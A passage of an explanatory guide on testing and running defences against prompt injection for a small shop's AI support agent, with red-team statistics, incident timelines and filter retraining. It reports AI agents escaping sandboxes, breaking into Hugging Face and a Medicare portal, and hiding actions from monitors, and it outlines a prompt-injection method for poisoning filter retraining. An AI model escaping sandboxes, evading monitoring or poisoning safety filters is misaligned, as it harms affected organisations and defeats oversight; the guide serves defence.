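Next, the shop runs a few hundred ordinary emails through the defended copy and counts how many the agent completes, refuses or hands to staff. It repeats this with attacks present, because a defence can affect the two results differently. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a "Sanitizer", a language model that removes suspicious instructions from each tool result before the agent reads it. These are their AgentDojo results with GPT-4o:

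| | No defence | Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 57.7% | 0% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 50.0% | 69.2% |
| Tasks completed with no attack | 83.0% | 74.1% |

The Sanitizer improves the results in the first two rows, but most of the shop's mail is harmless, so the shop would mainly notice the drop in the last row.

Tests often include too few harmless tasks to measure false positives reliably. CodeIPI found no false positives with any model, but it has only ten harmless tasks. A system that wrongly flags a quarter of harmless tasks would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the ten (0.75¹⁰).

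The shop should run fixed attacks first, since they take less effort than adaptive ones. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also measured low attack success rates on three other benchmarks and conclude that the benchmarks are too easy. On one of them, Agent Security Bench, 16.3% of attacks still succeeded. They attribute this to scoring that counts any use of certain tools as a success, even when the tool does something harmless.

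They propose testing in three stages. Testers start with known attack texts, then try texts that disguise the malicious request more cleverly, and finally use a language model that has information about the defence and rewrites its attacks after each failure. To keep the cost down, testers move to the next stage only when the attacks in the previous one fail. The shop should add human testers at the end if it can afford them, since people beat the automated search in the tests by Nasr and colleagues.

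An organization that buys an architectural control will probably find few adaptive test results to rely on. *guardscope* (2026) counts the Progent experiment by Narisetty and colleagues as the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor. That count omits the attacks by Progent's own developers and those in AutoDojo, but there are still few tests when these are included.

### Find, fix and verify

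After developers fix the weaknesses a test has found, they need to test the fixes on attacks they haven't seen. For example, in a two-week pilot with Anthropic, the British AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and tested whether Claude Code's auto mode would block them. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and recommendations. Anthropic then changed auto mode's classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to.

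The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The held-out set shows whether the fix works beyond the examples that prompted it. If Anthropic had only taught the classifier to recognise those examples, the miss rate on them would have fallen with no benefit against new attacks. The drop from 12% to 7% combines the two sets, so it doesn't measure performance on held-out attacks alone. If the old version also missed 12% of the held-out attacks, the new version would miss about 7.8% of them (half of the 12% missed before, plus 2% of the 88% caught before), which suggests that most of the improvement carried over. The 2% also shows why testers should rerun attacks that a control has already stopped, since fixing one weakness can create another.

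Neither company's account of the exercise gives the false positive rate before and after the fix, a serious omission because the classifier may simply have become stricter. Anthropic also warns that the 7% applies to attacks designed to find the classifier's weak points, not to real traffic.

The shop could ask an outside tester, or an employee who doesn't work on the agent, to hold back a fifth of its attacks and tell the developers only the overall result. Once the developers have read a held-out attack to fix something, it should be moved in with the other attacks and the tester needs a new one to replace it.

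The shop should repeat the tests after every change of model, prompt, tool or policy. In *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), Apollo Research expects a new version of a monitor to trigger a new round of attacks, because companies update monitors and models separately. A single setting can also change the results greatly. In Anthropic's coding tests, an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded in 23 of 40 scenarios when Claude Opus 4.8 used extended thinking, and in 38 when it didn't.

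It's easy to lose track of which version a result describes. *MetaPI* (2026) stores each result under a key computed from the attack, the defence, the system prompt, the step limit and every model that could affect the outcome. If any of these changes, so does the key, and the old result no longer matches. The shop could add its tool list and policy file to the key. *MetaPI* also excludes runs without a usable verdict from the total. If 20 of the shop's 100 attacks crash and none of the others succeed, the result is zero out of 80.

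### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test planted instructions against Claude Code and Codex in July 2026. The test consisted of ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios, which Trajectory Labs withheld from Anthropic. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

As with the browser tests of Opus 5, the true rate could still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of no success in *n* attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

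p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 720 attempts, the bound is about 0.4%. But the ten attempts at each scenario are probably correlated, as repeated attempts on Opus 4.5 were. If *r* is the correlation between attempts at the same scenario, the 720 attempts are worth roughly

720 / (1 + 9r)

independent ones.

| Correlation *r* | Equivalent independent attempts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
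| 0.3 | 195 | 1.5% |
| 1, so that each scenario counts once | 72 | 4.1% |

Nobody can estimate *r* from a test with no successes, but other tests show that it can be large. In Anthropic's adaptive tests of Opus 5 with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded in coding and 0.54% succeeded when the model operated a graphical interface. The coding successes came from 13 of the 40 scenarios, while all of the roughly 15 graphical interface successes came from one of the 14 scenarios. The cautious reading of the Trajectory Labs result is therefore that up to 4% of similar scenarios might fail within ten attempts.

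Neither bound covers attacks adapted to the defence. The test attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't one of the models tested, and the formula assumes that future attacks will resemble them. In August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a different kind of attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. It worked in 10 of 15 runs, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. However, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, accepts a reader's point that the attack misled the agent about its environment rather than planting instructions.

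The test is also weak evidence of what auto mode adds, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. With permission checks off and no extra safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 runs if that covers the same three models. Even if auto mode had no effect, there would be about a one-in-four chance that both successes fell in the unprotected runs.

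The same attacks were much more informative about Codex. Of these, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer, so the reviewer stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic, which paid for the test, notes that OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before the results came out.

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of scenarios fail, the shop would need about 300 different scenarios without a failure. Running 30 scenarios ten times each would not be enough. Comparing two defences can take even more scenarios. Shaw calculates that a test needs 62 attack scenarios per defence to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the attack success rate from 60% to 35%. By the same method, detecting a drop from 5% to 2.5% takes about 900 per defence. In Shaw's own test of GPT-5.6 Terra, one in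 43 attacks succeeded without a control that limits the available tools, and none succeeded with it. Shaw rightly doesn't claim that the control helped.

### Two filters that miss the same attacks

Suppose the shop buys two filters, A and B, and each misses 10% of attacks. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and expect 1% to get past both. But the correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

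Out of 1,000 attacks, filter A misses 100. If the filters' errors are independent, filter B misses 10 of those, and the combined miss rate is 1%. If half of A's misses also get past B, 50 attacks reach the agent and the rate is 5%. In the worst case, B misses every attack that A misses, and the rate stays at 10%. The shop can measure the overlap by running B on the attacks that A missed.

Anthropic says that auto mode's probe and classifier "fail independently". They check different material, which should reduce shared failures but can't guarantee independence. A planted request could get past both if it were worded as ordinary business and asked for an action that the user's own vague request might cover. Anthropic's browser results are for the two layers together, so they don't test the claim. Errors also overlapped in the study of 1,053 testers, where 110 dangerous commands got past both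 tester and classifier, compared with about 100 expected if the errors were independent.

Tests on fixed attacks underestimate the overlap because an adaptive attacker can reword an email until it gets past both filters. A second filter also adds false alarms. If A and B each wrongly block 5% of harmless emails and their false alarms are independent, the shop wrongly blocks 9.75% of harmless emails.

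When a filter is combined with an architectural control, the shop should calculate the combined miss rate separately for each path on its map. The limit on order lookups stops a request for a stranger's address however the email is worded, so unless the code has a fault, the filter's misses on that path don't matter. The limit doesn't stop false complaints about a $40 lamp, so the combined miss rate for those is the same as the filter's.

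### Questions for a vendor

Buyers and auditors can ask for most of this without running tests themselves. The answers in the last column should not count as evidence, no matter how good the accompanying score is.

| Question | A useful answer | No evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What did the attacker know, and how many tries did he get? | He knew the defence and had 200 attempts at each goal | "Experts have tested it" |
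| What counted as a successful attack? | A stated change in accounts, files or sent messages | A rate with no definition |
| How often did the attacks work with the defence off? | Often enough to measure a difference | Never, or nobody tried |
| How much ordinary work did the system complete? | Figures with and without the defence, on work like the buyer's | Only the share of attacks blocked |
| Were the attacks adapted to this defence? | Yes, by people or software that could learn from failures | A perfect score on published attack texts, offered as proof against new ones |
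| Did the developers tune the defence on the same attacks? | No, an outside tester held some back | Yes, or they don't know |
| How many different scenarios were there? | Separate counts of scenarios and attempts | "99.9% blocked", with no counts |
| Which versions did the test cover? | The model, prompt, tools and policy on sale now | An earlier product, with no retest |
| How do the layers work together? | The share of one layer's misses that the next one caught | Miss rates multiplied together |

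An auditor should also ask for the records of individual runs and read ten failed attacks picked at random, checking whether the planted text reached the model and what stopped each attack. The benchmark in Shaw's audit had kept only overall percentages, so nobody could have found the undelivered attacks from its reports. If a vendor hasn't kept run records either, the auditor cannot tell a secure product from a broken test.

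## Running the system: monitoring, response and accountability

Testing before launch covers only the attacks the testers thought of, on the version they tested, so after launch people have to notice what it missed and act on it. These organisational controls have less measured evidence behind them than filters or permission limits, partly because nobody can run the same incident twice, with and without a response plan. The shop should still give each duty to a named owner, or an alarm may reach several people who each assume someone else is handling it.

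| Duty | Owner at the shop | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Release the agent in stages | Head of support | Developers' accounts of problems they found in internal use |
| Log actions and the origin of data | Lead engineer | Real incidents that companies found only in old logs |
| Review alerts | Supervisor on shift | Calculations and filter tests, but no study of a support desk |
| Limit and ban accounts | Fraud manager | A model developer's case studies |
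| Switch off tools | Anyone on shift | Analogy with ordinary security |
| Handle vulnerability reports | Lead engineer | Many flaws that outsiders found |
| Respond to incidents | Managing director | Expert advice and one well-documented failure |
| Review model and tool changes | An engineer who didn't make the change | Test results that shifted after updates |

### Releasing and changing the agent in stages

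The shop can start by having the agent draft replies for staff to send, then let it answer 5% of emails on its own, and add the refund function last. At 2,000 emails a day, the agent would answer 100 a day on its own, or 300 in three days. If none of those 300 replies is wrong and the emails are typical, the shop can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

A small stage like this will find common faults, such as an agent that cancels things nobody mentioned, but it's a poor way to find attacks. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, 100 emails a day will include one about every 100 days, and fraudsters may not target the agent until it can make payments.

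In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a new model it was using internally often kept trying when a sandbox blocked it, including by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox. Earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) sets three stages for new models: research in sandboxes, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. This rule is sensible, but no one has compared it with releasing models all at once.

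The evidence for reviewing changes is better, since Apollo Research's retest of auto mode found new misses as well as improvements. In a self-report published in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, one developer lists changes to infrastructure and application code among its reasons for repeating attack tests. The shop should treat connecting its courier's parcel tracker as a new release, even though the model is the same.

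### Logs and alerts

For each action, the shop's log should record the tool call, the monitor's decision, the versions of the model and policy, and where each value came from. An entry might look like this:

`refund $40 | order 4711 | item "lamp" from email 88213, attachment 2 | policy 14 | allowed`

If staff later find a planted instruction in that attachment, they can list every action that used text from it. The agent must not be able to edit the log.

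The best evidence for keeping logs comes from companies that found serious incidents months late. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the disclosure prompted the company to review its own records, where it found three cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems.

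That review covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a fourth case. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of them. Staff came across that set in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Anthropic found no further case as serious.

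One lesson for the shop is that ordinary software should list the logs to search, so that the search doesn't depend on an agent's judgment of what is relevant. Another is that keeping logs for 90 days looks too short, because the fourth incident dated from January and a company that deleted its logs after 90 days would never have found it. The shop's logs contain home addresses, which is still a reason to restrict who can read them and to set some later deletion date.

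Alerts help only where monitoring is running. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that before the summer, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their largest training runs, and left out some other work in which models used tools. OpenAI has since widened the coverage. It uses probes that check every token a model produces and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which use more computing power.

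The shop's supervisor can read the ten or so false alarms a day, but also needs the authority to act on a real alarm without calling a meeting.

### Accounts, off switches and outside reports

The limit of two automatic refunds a month works only if a fraudster can't start again under a new name, so the shop should count refunds by payment card and delivery address as well as by account. This is ordinary fraud control, and no study has measured how well it works against people who attack AI agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations the company found and disrupted over eight months. Such cases are evidence that a company can catch some misusers, but not of what share it catches or how many come back.

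An off switch should be a setting in the shop's monitor, outside the model. Turning off refunds should block new calls at once, cancel the agent's access tokens and hold the payments due the next morning. Anyone on shift should be allowed to use the switch on suspicion alone, because staff can issue refunds by hand for a few hours without much trouble. The shop should practise using it, since an untested switch may stop new refunds but not those already in the queue.

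Outsiders found EchoLeak, ZombieAgent and the Rovo flaws, which is a strong reason to accept vulnerability reports. Anthropic's bounties also drew thousands of hours of attacks on its filters. The benefit of a bounty is less clear for a lamp shop, which can't offer $15,000 and may get mostly worthless reports. Publishing an address for reports costs almost nothing, but someone has to read them.

### The Medicare portal

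In June 2026, an OpenAI agent with a harmless research task broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government released on November 23.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
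| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a review of old runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff see the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
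| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. The agent did see unpublished statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovering the incident and giving notice "validating and investigating the facts".

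Public anger centred on those 29 days, but OpenAI took longer, up to 54 days, to discover the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on October 6 that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

Kwon apologised at the hearing and said, "Our response here was not good enough," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said OpenAI would now tell affected organisations at once, even with partial information, and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. It had also begun to monitor training in real time, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon says this monitoring let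 the company warn New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is one case and the account is OpenAI's own.

On September 16, six days after it emailed Services Australia, OpenAI published a timetable for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify an outside organisation, have no fixed deadline. So a victim could still wait longest, unless the promise of immediate notice overrides the timetable.

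Late reporting of breaches is common in ordinary security too. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, the agency reported 165 data breaches of its own to the privacy regulator over seven years, and it reported 117 of them (71%) at least 50 days after learning of them.

*Deployment corrections* (2023) argued for contingency plans for dangerous models that get past the checks before release. It's expert advice about advanced models, and no trial has compared companies with and without such plans. But the Medicare case supports writing the plan down beforehand. If the shop's agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, the plan might be:

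1. The supervisor switches off replies and order lookups and saves a copy of the logs.
2. The engineer uses the origins in the log to find other customers the same attack reached.
3. The managing director telephones the customer that day, even if the shop doesn't yet know how the leak happened.
4. The engineer fixes the fault and adds the attack to the shop's tests.
5. The head of support turns the functions back on one at a time.

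The third step needs a deadline and a named person, because engineers will usually want one more day to be sure of the facts.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped and changed

Model developers can also pause training, which is a larger step than switching off a deployed system. On August 18, OpenAI announced stricter security and said it had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned runs remained on hold.

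About a month later, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused again, this time for 11 days, and resumed on October 1. It cut its training environments off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes an OpenAI statement saying that the agents found unknown flaws in software it used, escaped sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed those weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it restarted.

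The second pause is better evidence than the first because OpenAI tested the new controls and found that they needed repairs, but it doesn't show that the repairs were enough. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found several other flaws in a pilot review earlier in 2026. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

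In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), Anthropic blamed its own incidents partly on a "failure of operational security". It halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model from November to January, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. He called the delay a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic is moving dozens of employees from model development to cybersecurity, monitoring and safeguards, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

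These pauses show that companies under commercial pressure can stop, at least briefly, but not how much risk a pause removes. The useful precedent for the shop is OpenAI's break-out test before the October restart. After an incident, the shop should decide which tests the agent must pass before anyone turns refunds back on. Otherwise, it will probably turn them back on when the queue gets long.

### Retraining a filter on new attacks

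Filters go out of date as attackers find new wording. Rapid response is a method of updating them quickly. When someone discovers an attack that got past the filter, a language model writes many variations of it. The developers then train the filter on these variations and on harmless text, so that it learns to recognise the type of attack and not just one example.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe such a system at the Chinese security company Sangfor, which has used it since April 2026 to update a filter with 1.7 billion parameters. Staff confirm each new threat and supply a description with at least 30 examples. To find harmful topics that nobody has named yet, the software gives each conversation *x* a novelty score:

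s(x) = (1/10) Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)))

Here φ turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, cos measures how similar two lists are, and the sum runs over the ten training examples *x*′ closest to *x*. A high score means the filter has never trained on anything similar. When at least 30 high-scoring conversations form a group, staff decide whether they show a new kind of harm.

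Language models then write about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless. If the new topic is help with gambling, for example, the harmless half consists of legitimate requests about gambling, so the filter can't just learn to block the subject. The current filter classifies each example eight times, and the system keeps every example the filter gets wrong or is unsure about, but only some of the easy ones. The system then trains a new filter from the original base model on the examples kept from all rounds. The new filter is ready for release if its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier one.

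Two of the rounds corrected opposite faults:

| Threat | Attacks caught, March version | Attacks caught, retrained | Harmless items flagged, March version | Harmless items flagged, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6% | 98.9% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 97.4% | 97.7% | 66.9% | 1.7% |

A round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours when Sangfor's staff did the work by hand. Between April and June, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data, and staff took over. The filter's scores on six general benchmarks stayed level or rose slightly.

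Sangfor reported these figures for its own product, and the test sets came mostly from its own traffic. The retrained filter also did well on three published attacks that it hadn't trained on, which makes the result more convincing. But nobody tested the new versions against adaptive attacks, and the filter handles only single exchanges. The measured time begins when staff start to confirm a threat, so it excludes both the time an attack goes unnoticed and the release review. Until the new filter is in place, the shop's refund caps have to limit the loss.

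### How attackers can poison the retraining

Rapid response trains a filter on text that attackers wrote. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, exploited this with prompt injection. They added an instruction to working jailbreaks that applies only when a model is asked to write variations. The jailbreak looks normal when the defenders check it. But when they pass it to the model that writes the training data, the model produces harmless questions of the attacker's choice instead of variations, and the system labels those questions as attacks.

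The training set had 6,000 items. Each submitted jailbreak produced about three of them, so 18 poisoned submissions were enough to poison about 1% of the data. The filter then blocked every harmless multiple-choice question in the test. Other versions of the attack made it block 98% of harmless questions about professional law, or nearly all those that mentioned ChatGPT, while it handled most other text normally. A fraudster could use the same method to make the shop's filter block every complaint about a certain brand of lamp.

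A second attack trains the filter to miss harmful requests that mention a theme the attacker has chosen. The attacker takes harmless texts on that theme, such as requests for help with an AI image generator, removes every mention of the theme, and gets the remainder into the training data labelled as attacks. The theme then appears only in harmless text, so the filter learns to treat it as a sign of safety. When Huang and colleagues added the theme to harmful requests, the filter missed up to 96% of them.

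They say that Anthropic uses rapid response in production, but they didn't attack its system. They built their own version, with Meta's Llama Guard 4 as the filter and Google's Gemini models to write the variations. Before publishing, they warned the developers they thought might be affected.

They also tested two safeguards. The first, a model that inspected each submission, missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At that miss rate, an attacker would need about 175 poisoned submissions to get 18 through. The second safeguard used a version of Meta SecAlign, the model trained to resist injections, to write the variations. This reduced false positives on the law questions from 98% to zero. However, the injections were handwritten and fixed, and Nasr and colleagues have beaten a version of that model with adaptive attacks.

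A safer design would treat collected attacks as untrusted content, like any other email. Staff can describe the new attack in their own words and write a few examples, so the model that produces the training data never reads the attacker's text. Adding the submitted texts directly to the training data doesn't solve the problem, because the hidden password also worked that way. Sangfor keeps its human confirmation step partly to make poisoning harder, but its models still read the collected examples, and no one has tested the step against this attack.

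Before releasing a retrained filter, the developers should also check false positives separately for each kind of harmless mail. If one email in 1,000 mentions the lamp brand, blocking all of them raises the overall false positive rate only from 0.5% to 0.6%, which is easy to miss. This check won't find a hidden password, since the tester would have to guess the theme. Developers should therefore record where every training example came from and keep the previous version ready. Sangfor trains each version from the base model, which helps because once the developers remove a bad round's data, the next version is unaffected by it. A shop that buys its filter should ask the vendor who approves new training data and how quickly the vendor can go back to an older version.

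### Guidance and law

The shop isn't legally required to follow advice from OWASP and the NCSC, or the AI risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. They are useful as checklists, and a customer or insurer may ask whether the shop follows them.

Some newer laws apply to the companies that build models. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires model builders to disclose how they manage risks, CIO Dive reports, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers developers' work to reduce risk and the technical documents that officials can review. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company plans to meet both, including how it detects, investigates and reports serious incidents. The shop doesn't normally take on these duties by renting a model, but it can read the published documents before choosing a vendor.

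The EU AI Act also sets separate duties for organisations that deploy AI systems. These duties depend on what the system does. Legislators changed some of the dates in July 2026, so a company operating in the EU should check the amended text rather than an older summary.

Data protection law is likely to affect the shop sooner. It generally applies to a leaked address whether an employee or an agent sent it. In Australia, an organisation has 30 days to assess a suspected breach. Services Australia's own auditors found that the agency was missing this deadline. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of security incidents that involve AI, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The government may also introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

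Until such a law exists, the shop's contract with its model vendor can require the vendor to report, within 48 hours, any incident that affects the shop, with whatever facts the vendor has. The contract can also require the vendor to phone a named person as well as send an email.
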